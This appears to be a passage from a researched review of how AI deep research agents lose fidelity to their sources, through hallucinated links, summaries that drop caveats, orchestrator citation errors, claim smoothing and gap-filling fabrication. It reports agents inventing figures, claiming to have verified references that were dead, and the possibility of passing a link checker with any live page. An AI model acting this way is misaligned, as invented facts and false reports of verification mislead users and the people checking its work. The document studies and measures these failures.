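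Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but some of the likely errors would make the rates too high. The method counts a real page as hallucinated if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it. It also can't distinguish an invented address from a real one that the agent copied with a typo.

The checking software may also have inflated the count of hallucinated links. It ignored servers that returned a 403, but it counted failed connections and "too many requests" refusals as dead links. In the main study, a working page that failed in either of these ways would count as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. The team later opened a sample of links from another dataset in a full browser. Nearly all of the "too many requests" links worked, and about half of the failed connections led to sites that were still operating.

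Other errors make the rates too low. Zhang requested random, made-up addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 (success) status. An invented address on one of those sites would count as live. The 13.3% and 3.5% are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low, although a gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the products.

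These are also estimates for 2025 products. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found a lower rate in ordinary chatbot conversations. They analyzed chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through more recent models. Using similar classes, they found that 1 to 2% of cited links were hallucinated. However, they used a stricter test, counting a link as hallucinated only if the server explicitly reported that the page didn't exist. The answers averaged about eight links at most, so the results are weak evidence of whether deep research agents have improved.

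Some of the links that Amani and colleagues classified as hallucinated had appeared in the search results, so the model can't have invented them. This supports the doubts about the archive, since at least some of these links probably led to real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them.

### Checking links automatically

Dead links are one of the easier problems to fix. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line tool that an agent can call before it finishes an answer. The tool requests each address and labels it live if the server returns a 200. If the server returns a 404, the tool checks a web archive and labels the address either dead or probably hallucinated. It labels everything else unknown.

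The team tested the tool with three models on 435 ExpertQA questions. The share of links that the tool could confirm as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, the share was still 7.5% after checking. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

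These models used search to answer, and the team didn't test the tool on deep research agents, which produce far more links. The status of another 10 to 20% of the links remained unknown, mostly because sites blocked the tool. When the researchers opened a sample of the unknown links from the original answers in a full browser, 11% were dead.

A link checker also doesn't catch a live page that fails to support the claim. An agent could pass the check by replacing a dead link with any working page on the same subject. Rao and colleagues propose a stricter remedy that lets a model cite only pages it has visited. Under that rule, Luna would have lost 86% of its citations in the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues studied.

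## What is lost in notes, summaries and handoffs between agents

Even when an agent has retrieved the full text of a page, the summaries made before the final report can omit a finding's qualifications or which page it came from.

### Why agents compress

Long runs outgrow the context window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, gives the example of an agent that compares eight review articles on aging research. The articles total about 329,000 tokens (words and parts of words). Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, so a shorter context can help even before the agent reaches the limit.

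The guide covers two ways to shorten an agent's history. *Compaction*, or context compression, replaces the whole history with a summary, by default once the history reaches 150,000 tokens. The guide describes this as "lossy by design". *Clearing* deletes old search results and page texts but keeps a record that the agent requested them, so the agent can fetch them again.

Teams of agents also compress what they read because they divide the reading. Anthropic's engineers wrote in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (June 2025) that "the essence of search is compression". In the Research feature they describe, each subagent condenses the most important parts of its reading for the lead agent. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and passes only 50 to 100 tokens to the main agent. Anthropic recommends this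 design for tasks with clear criteria for what to extract. Research often lacks such criteria, because a detail in one subagent's sources may prove important only in light of what another subagent has read.

### How a finding loses its caveat

Dates, units, denominators and qualifiers are easy to cut because a sentence still reads well without them. Suppose a hospital also studied the invented town that closed its High Street to cars, and an agent used one of the hospital's findings.

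| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's study | "From June 2022 to May 2023, emergency visits for asthma fell by 30%, from 20 to 14, among children living within 500 meters of the street. A change this small could be due to chance." | – |
| Snippet | "emergency visits for asthma fell by 30%, from 20 to 14, among children living within 500 meters of the street" | The dates and the warning are gone |
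| Subagent's note | "Child asthma emergencies near the street fell 30% after the closure (hospital study)" | The counts are gone |
| Orchestrator's summary | "Health: nitrogen dioxide down 18%, child asthma emergencies down 30%" | The area and both sources are gone |
| Report | "Cleaner air has cut childhood asthma emergencies in the town by 30%", citing the university's air-quality study | The source is wrong, and the sentence adds a cause and a wider area |

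Every step keeps the 30% figure, but a reader of the report can't tell that it represents six hospital visits. Most steps look harmless on their own. For instance, the note agrees with the snippet, and the snippet is an exact quotation. The claim about cleaner air appears only in the final sentence, so it is a writing-stage error.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measured a similar loss in summaries of company filings. The researchers split each filing into single facts and labeled them as headline results, context or boilerplate. Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in management's discussion of the results but only 9% of those in the summaries. When a model reached a different decision from the summary than from the filing, restoring the missing context brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding boilerplate or random facts did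 so in 16 to 19%. Summaries of earnings calls, which are shorter, kept most of the context.

Some formats also have no place to record uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a structured field, which can store a value without showing that the agent was unsure of it. Later agents then treat the value as settled.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

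Checking a finished report can reveal that a citation fails, but not which agent caused the failure. To find out, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's output with the material it had received. They assumed that this material was correct, so they held each agent responsible only for its own changes.

For each sentence that needs a citation, a language-model judge, GPT-5 mini, works through these checks:

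1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
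4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

The software also checks that the copied passages appear word for word in the inputs, and reruns the judge if they don't. For verbatim extracts from a page, the judge only checks whether the full page supports the extract.

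A hallucination in this sense isn't always a fabrication, because a subagent may have read a page that supports the orchestrator's claim even though the orchestrator's notes don't.

The method also misses most omissions. In the hospital example, the subagent's note could go straight to the orchestrator, and the report could repeat it and cite the hospital's study. The judge would pass the sentence despite the missing warning about chance, because the sentence agrees with the note. The error rates below therefore include what agents added or cited wrongly, but few of the caveats they dropped.

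To test the judge, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from one of the systems. Two people labeled each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the human label for 76% of the sentences, and the judge and humans agreed on the supporting passages for 75%. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower.

### Combining pages is harder than condensing one

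Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks. All three have a search component that condenses pages, researcher agents that write notes, and an orchestrator that produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the first draft. For each of 20 tasks, the team sampled up to ten sentences from each type of agent.

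| System | Output | Model | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Extracts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Plan | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
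| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Draft report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Final report | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The systems made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9% of cases when they condensed a single page, and far more often when they combined pages, even a few. For example, AI-Q's search summaries cover at most three pages each, and 62.0% of their sentences contained a mistake.

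AI-Q and MS-Agent give lower-level work to weaker models, so the table can't separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of its model. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the difference in models explains why hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit fits that explanation, since it uses one small model throughout and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations.

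The task seems to matter as well. GPT-5 nano is the weakest model in MS-Agent, yet its summaries of single pages had the fewest mistakes, while the stronger GPT-5 mini did much worse at writing notes and drafts. Single-page summaries have an advantage because their source is known automatically, so the agent can't cite the wrong page. But 92% of the mistakes in MS-Agent's notes were hallucinations, so about 43% of the sentences contained one (0.466 × 0.92). Citation rules alone can't explain the gap between 43% and the summaries' 0.9%. Separating the effect of the task from that of the model would require running one system with the same model in every role, then repeating the test with a different model.

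### Why most errors begin with the orchestrator

A mistake in a note only matters to the reader if it ends up in the report. To trace the errors that reached it, Hirsch and colleagues started with sentences in the report that their cited sources didn't support. They tested the orchestrator's work first. If the orchestrator had made a mistake, they attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, they followed the supporting passages back to the agents that had written them and tested those agents in the same way, until they found a mistake or reached an original page.

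Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with a researcher, although the researchers made mistakes in their notes at more than twice the orchestrator's rate. By these figures, roughly 35 of every 100 sentences in AI-Q's reports failed because of the orchestrator and 6 because of a researcher.

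This is partly because many sentences in the notes never reach the report. The orchestrator also makes mistakes that better notes wouldn't prevent. About 70% of its errors concerned citations, and the most common was leaving the citation out. In one case, it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the note's link to the letter.

The method's rules for assigning errors also raise the orchestrator's share. If a researcher writes a note without a citation and the orchestrator uses it, the error counts against the orchestrator, on the grounds that it should have left the note out. Tracing also stops at the first mistake, so when a sentence is faulty, any fault in the note behind it is not counted. Perfecting the orchestrator would therefore remove less than 84.7% of the errors.

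Errors that begin in a search summary or with a researcher agent can be hard to spot in the finished report. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included a made-up commitment by the US Space Force to share data on objects near the Moon. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the summary's links, and the orchestrator then repeated it too. The links in the report led to real articles, but none of them mentioned the commitment. In another run, a researcher agent invented commands for scheduling changes in the size of a Google computing cluster. The orchestrator turned them into a vague recommendation and kept the link to Google's documentation, which made the invention harder to notice.

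In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the reporter each caused about half the errors. Almost all the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, partly because some final reports cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator caused all of that system's errors, and 95% of them were hallucinations. The orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so that measure evidently doesn't detect this problem.

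### Changing what agents hand over

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
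| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality score. But the standard errors for recall were three to four points, so these gains could be due to chance. The improvement in precision from using snippets is somewhat more convincing. The team didn't test the two changes together.

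After the instruction, uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but all citation-related errors fell only from 70% to 60%. The share of other citation errors therefore rose from 22% to 47%, possibly because the orchestrator often responded to the instruction by adding an incomplete citation when it should have dropped the claim.

Snippets would prevent some of the losses in the hospital example. The orchestrator would see that visits fell from 20 to 14, but not the warning about chance, which was already missing from the snippet. Anthropic's Research system goes further. According to *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, subagents can save their work outside the conversation, so less of it is lost on the way to the lead agent. However, a saved file only helps if an agent opens it, and the system's citation subagent can't restore a caveat to a sentence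 that another agent has written.

Information can also be lost when an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a system that builds AI tools, in which the coding subagent starts each call with a new conversation and sees only the orchestrator's request. The orchestrator sometimes had a required detail, such as the name of a data field, but left it out of the request. A research orchestrator could likewise ask a subagent for evidence on asthma without mentioning that the user wants only studies with a comparison group.

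### Summaries of an agent's own history

Researchers have developed many ways for a single agent to summarize its own earlier work, but they have mostly tested whether the agent still finds the right answer.

ReSum (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls a separate model to summarize the history when the context window is nearly full. The agent then starts again with only the question and the summary. On three sets of short-answer questions, ReSum raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points over agents that keep their full history until the window is full. The gain on BrowseComp shrank from 6.8 points with a 32,000-token window to 2.3 points with a 128,000-token window. The main experiments scored only the final answers. The reward for training agents to use the summaries also depended on the final answer, so training did not penalize a false detail in a summary unless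 it changed that answer.

AgentFold avoids repeatedly summarizing its full history. After each step, the agent either summarizes that step separately or merges it with earlier ones into a single summary. In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume, without measuring it, that each new summary of the full history has a 1% chance of losing a certain detail. At that rate, a detail from the first step has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 100 steps, AgentFold's context contained only about 7,000 tokens, 92% fewer than that of an agent that kept everything. AgentFold scored 36.2% on BrowseComp. The team's four benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not whether the summaries match the pages.

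One of the example summaries is "Confirmed that XYZ does not fit all criteria after checking several sources". With only this summary, an agent looking for one answer can safely move on to the next candidate, but an agent writing a report would no longer have a record of which sources it had checked or what they contained.

Compression can lose details a report needs because the methods aim to preserve what guides the agent's next steps. According to *FOCUS* (2026), compression has to preserve the information an agent needs for future decisions, but doesn't have to faithfully reconstruct every past event. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly judges compression by whether it changes the agent's next actions. A summary can therefore keep enough for the agent to choose the right searches but omit a sample size that the report needs.

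The research agent QUEST keeps more of the evidence. Its summaries have a separate category for facts it has already checked against source URLs (*QUEST*, 2026). This preserves the link to the source, but because the agent can reuse these facts without checking them again, a mistake in the first check could carry through to the report.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compares summaries with their sources, though for agents that operate apps. Of 26,881 entries in summaries by GPT-5.6 Luna, 17.9% had no source that the checker accepted. This is an upper bound, because the checker tends to reject doubtful entries. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, lacked a source, compared with 21.0% of recorded decisions and 67.7% of unfinished tasks. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in a summary, and in 22 of those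 29, nothing the agent had seen supported the entry.

Removing unsupported entries from summaries raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it can't recover what a summary left out. On one of the two sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries.

### Repeated rewriting

Some losses occur when an agent revises a document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured these losses by having models make an edit and then reverse it, which should restore the original document. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as recipes, computer code and sheet music.

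After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from a few edits in which the score dropped by at least ten points, while many other edits left the document almost intact. AgentFold's assumption of a steady 1% loss may therefore be a poor description of how details disappear. The weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for editing files and running code.

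These figures don't give an error rate for research reports, because the edits were deliberately demanding, many of the documents had unusual formats, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. Performance is also improving quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. However, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors built up similarly when models translated ordinary prose back and forth. Longer chains usually caused more distortion, and instructions to stay close to the original text reduced it.

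Research agents differ in how much of a draft they rewrite when they revise it. MS-Agent's orchestrator replaces selected passages. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator rewrites the whole draft each time, so correcting one paragraph can change a number in another.

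## How claims drift from their sources during writing

An agent can have accurate notes and still write an unfaithful sentence, because paraphrasing, shortening and combining findings can all change their meaning. Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator introduced most of the unsupported sentences in AI-Q's reports. STORM, which predates the commercial products, had a similar problem. Its citation recall and precision were about 85%, and according to Rao and colleagues, most of its remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections that weren't in the sources.

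### Seven forms of drift

These examples use the invented town that closed its High Street to cars.

| Form of drift | What the source says | What the report says |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or date | The council will review the closure in May 2027 | The council will review the closure in March 2027 |
| Dropped hedge | Traffic on Mill Lane may have increased slightly | Traffic on Mill Lane increased |
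| Widened scope | Most of the 60 shopkeepers who replied want more benches | Most residents want more benches |
| Correlation turned into cause | Three cafés opened in the year after the closure | The closure led three cafés to open |
| Two sources merged | Council: cycling on High Street rose by 20%. Newspaper: people make 3,000 cycle trips a day across the town | Cycling rose by 20%, to 3,000 trips a day |
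| Right fact, wrong citation | Newspaper: the town bridge closed for repairs in June | The bridge closed for repairs in June (citing the council's evaluation) |
| Gap filled from memory | No source mentions parking spaces | The scheme removed 45 parking spaces |

In the first five examples, the source is on the right subject and contains much of the claim. A reader who opens the link may recognize the topic and stop checking.

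For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write investment reports on large US companies, for comparison with reports by professional analysts. In one case they describe, an agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation in February 2024. The agent cited the regulator's page on the case, where the timetable gives the closing date as 3 November. The agent's date is wrong, but the link works, the page is about the right investigation, and the regulator did accept the commitments.

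Another report correctly stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, but cited an article that doesn't mention the number of shares.

Wrong dates made up only 1 to 6% of each agent's unsupported numerical claims, while figures from financial statements, such as revenue and profit, made up 14 to 24%. Numerical claims had less support than descriptive ones in seven of eight comparisons (four agents, each writing in two report formats), probably because a number has to match exactly, while a loose description can still count as supported.

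Numbers can also change within a report. One agent assumed that a company's revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its own table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2029, which is almost 10% a year. Haque and colleagues suspect that agents research each section separately, and that nothing forces the figures to match.

### Claim smoothing

A conclusion can misrepresent the evidence even when every page cited for it offers partial support. Suppose a report cites three trials of a drug and concludes that the drug works. If two of the trials found a benefit only in younger patients, the conclusion is too broad, but a checker that looks for some support in each trial would find that support.

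Singha Roy and colleagues call this *smoothing*. By their definition, a claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from combined evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. They measure it in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any hedges intact.
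2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the pages cited in the report for supporting evidence. Another searches the same pages for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. The software groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
4. GPT-5 decides how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence. A score of 1 means no change and 2 means an added caveat. A 3 means a change to something important, such as the scope or the level of confidence. A 4 means a much narrower or more mixed conclusion, and a 5 means a different one.

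The team treats a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The table covers the same seven systems whose opened links the team tried to count. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four benchmarks (ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics).

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages per report |
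|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 10–20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 19–31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 19–32 |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 14–18 |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 9–11 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | 31–49 |

Even the GPT-5.6 models, which did best, overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. These rates cover only main conclusions on questions that require combining many sources, so the rates for routine statements of fact would probably be lower.

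The rates also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first researcher on 56% of them, and the second researcher did so on 58%. But the first researcher agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's verdicts of material smoothing, so the true rates may be lower. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems, giving Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, while the first researcher gave them 1.96 and 2.71. The systems ranked in the same order whether the judge was GPT-5, the first researcher, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5 favoring OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain Gemini's poor result.

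Three patterns recurred:

- **Combining findings into a stronger claim.** Gemini's agent presented a combination of satellite positioning, motion sensors and laser mapping as a guarantee against even a perfect fake GPS signal. The evidence showed only that the combination often detects such attacks or limits the damage.
- **Widening the scope.** Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning generalizes to new situations while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, tends to memorize. The cited pages included direct evidence that fine-tuning can generalize too, and sometimes does better.
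- **Treating an open question as settled.** One report said a way of training models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem that their data differ. In the sources, performance still got worse as the differences grew.

The wording of the question also matters. When a question presupposed a winner, such as "Which approach is more promising, and why?", the systems tended to drop qualifications to justify choosing one. People overgeneralize too, but apparently less often. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize as summaries by people.

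Smoothing depends partly on the instructions a model is given. The team had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their own ResearcherBench reports, giving them the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or both.

| Version | Luna: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
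| Full text only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions told the models to state the conditions behind each result, mention disagreements, and avoid conclusive language or combined claims that the sources didn't justify. The score penalizes failures to do these things, so some improvement was expected. With both changes, the reports were 30 to 40% longer and contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions, so the models didn't improve by writing less. Many conclusions stayed the same, with added caveats. For instance, Luna still recommended a layered approach to training medical models on separate sets of patient data, but added that the documents didn't show that it would eliminate the technical or legal barriers.

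### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations for individual claims. They gave 14 language models web search and asked them to write cited reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. A language model judged the topic match and the factual support.

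For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81 to 96% of citations led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst. The three open-source models produced a cited report for only 17 to 40% of the questions.

The gap between relevance and support may come partly from how search works. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that retrieval systems usually rank pages by their similarity to the query. A page can closely resemble a claim and still contradict it.

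Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but some models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 attempts. All 14 rates are consistent with 30 attempts per model, so the study may be smaller than reported.

The team also varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

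| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores for working links and relevant pages stayed at 92% or higher at every level. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for models to report facts accurately.

GPT-5.4's score fell unevenly, though. It dropped 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and about 20 between 100 and 150. The team doesn't report how many citations it checked at each level. The published percentages at two calls could have come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Opus 4.6. The samples may have been larger, but if they were that small, one or two different verdicts could have changed the scores at two calls considerably.

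The scoring method could also produce part of the decline:

- **It scores each citation separately.** If a sentence combines findings from two pages and cites both, each page supports only half of it. Both citations can fail even though the two pages together support the whole sentence. An agent that reads more pages has more opportunities to write such sentences.
- **It extends citations backwards.** A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the agent may not have meant it to cover.
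- **The judge may not have seen the whole page.** For the relevance check, the software cut each page to its first 5,000 characters. The description of the factual check doesn't mention a limit, but if the same one applied, the judge would have rejected correct details from further down the page.
- **The agreement between the judge and people is unknown.** The team reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand while adjusting the judge, but doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

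The claims probably also change as an agent searches more. After two searches, it can report a few main facts. After 150, it can add details and comparisons that are harder to get right. The number of supported claims can then rise while their share falls. For example, if 8 of 10 claims are supported in a short report and 23 of 60 in a long one, the long report has more supported claims but also 37 unsupported ones instead of 2.

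The test is reasonable evidence that more searching doesn't make a report's claims more faithful, and may make them less so. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect, especially GPT-5.4's fall to 17%.

### More sources or more text from each source

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) found that giving a research agent more to read made its citations more faithful. The agent ran on a laptop and used Qwen3-4B, a very small model by commercial standards. In each of 63 tasks, it wrote a cited brief on the research question of a published paper, using either papers it retrieved itself or those the published paper cited.

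Chaganti varied how much of each source the model was given while writing and used an automatic checker to measure the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

| Characters shown per source | Faithfulness with retrieved papers | Faithfulness with the original authors' papers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the first increase, from 400 to 800 characters. Better sources didn't make the agent more faithful, and at 400 characters it did worse with the original authors' papers. With retrieved papers, the average number of cited claims rose from 19.2 to 20.7, so the agent didn't improve by making fewer claims. A second checker found a similar rise with retrieved papers, from 44% to 61%.

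The experiment used one model and one random seed, and nobody compared either checker's verdicts with human ones. Every extract began at the top of the paper, so longer extracts reached past the title and into the abstract or beyond. The improvement could have come from the extra length or from the content of those sections. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, so the result is weak evidence about reading whole pages.

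The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Onweller and colleagues let the agent search more, which usually means more sources, while Chaganti showed the model more text from each source. Both results could have the same cause. An agent with room for 100,000 tokens of source text can read 10,000 tokens from each of 10 pages, but only 1,000 from each of 100. If more searching leaves less room for each page, faithfulness could fall for the reason Chaganti found. Onweller and colleagues don't report how much of each page their agents read, so this is only a possibility.

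The smoothing study offers some support for it. Systems that cited more pages tended to smooth more, but Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no correlation among reports by the same system (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). QUEST cited some of the fewest pages and still smoothed heavily. The number of sources therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least for broad conclusions. However, Luna and Sonnet 5 smoothed less when they had the full text of their sources.

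Giving models more source text doesn't always help. Chaganti notes that WebCiteS, a 2024 study, found that citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected snippets. A whole page may be better than its first few lines but worse than a well-chosen passage. To separate these effects, researchers would need to independently vary the number of sources, the amount of text from each and the choice of passages.

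In a separate test with shorter reports, Chaganti had the agent correct finished drafts by removing unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. Each method raised faithfulness from 44% to between 66 and 69%, but the reports then cited only 27 to 30% of the papers that the original authors had used, down from 39%.

### Filling gaps

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how agents fail, including what happens when a report is supposed to contain something the agent couldn't find. The team created FINDER, a set of 100 tasks, by asking experts to add requirements on length, format and content to the questions in DeepResearch Bench. They also used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a classification of failures. Five language models proposed categories, which the team merged and refined into 14 with help from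 three experts.

The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", meaning unsupported terms, methods or references that make a report look rigorous. It accounted for 19% of the failures, but this figure isn't the share of claims or reports that contained a fabrication.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes an agent that stated an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years. The figure was probably invented, since such precise data isn't public. Another agent listed 24 references and said it had verified all of them, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. Some agents planned to analyze a database, couldn't get access, and filled the empty sections with invented content instead of changing the plan.

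Fabrication tended to occur with a failure to gather enough information, which made up another 16% of failures. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that poor retrieval leads to fabrication. That is plausible and fits what Yu and colleagues found in two open-source systems, but the correlation could also arise because difficult tasks cause both problems.

Detailed instructions may make agents more likely to fill gaps in their evidence with unsupported claims. FINDER's tasks are longer, more detailed versions of earlier tasks, and most systems' citations were less accurate on them than on the originals. Each required section or table is another place where the agent may lack evidence. However, the longer tasks are also harder in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

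The 19% is approximate because agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the experts was tested only on three broad groups of failure (reasoning, retrieval and generation), not on the 14 types. They agreed well on the broad groups, scoring 0.74 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The word "strategic" also goes beyond the evidence, because a model that has learned to complete every section of a report could invent the same figures without intending to deceive.

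## How reports choose among sources and present disagreement

A report can mislead even if every sentence agrees with the page it cites. It may draw on only one side of a dispute, count copies of one source as separate evidence, or present a contested result as settled. Citation recall and precision don't detect these problems.

### Three studies, four write-ups

Suppose the town council asks how closing a street to cars affects shops' sales, and the agent finds studies of three other towns.

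| Town | Shops studied | Change in takings | Buses to the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderby | 200 | +12% | Every ten minutes |
| Birchley | 100 | +3% | Every hour |
| Cedarton | 100 | −9% | None |

It could write them up in four ways.

| Approach | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Pick one | Takings rose by 12% when Alderby closed its main street to cars |
| Average them | Across three towns, takings rose by an average of 2% |
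| List them | Takings rose by 12% in Alderby and 3% in Birchley, and fell by 9% in Cedarton |
| Explain the difference | Takings rose by 12% in Alderby and 3% in Birchley, which have buses to the street, and fell by 9% in Cedarton, which has none. Three towns are too few to show that buses made the difference |

The first version is true but leaves out the fall in Cedarton's takings. The average also hides that fall, and weighting the towns by number of shops would change it to 4.5%. The list is accurate but doesn't help the council judge which town is most like its own. The last version is the most useful, as long as the bus information comes from the sources and the report doesn't claim more than evidence from three towns can support.

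A citation checker would pass the first, third and fourth versions but might reject the average, because no source states it. The most misleading version could therefore score better than the average, which is less misleading.

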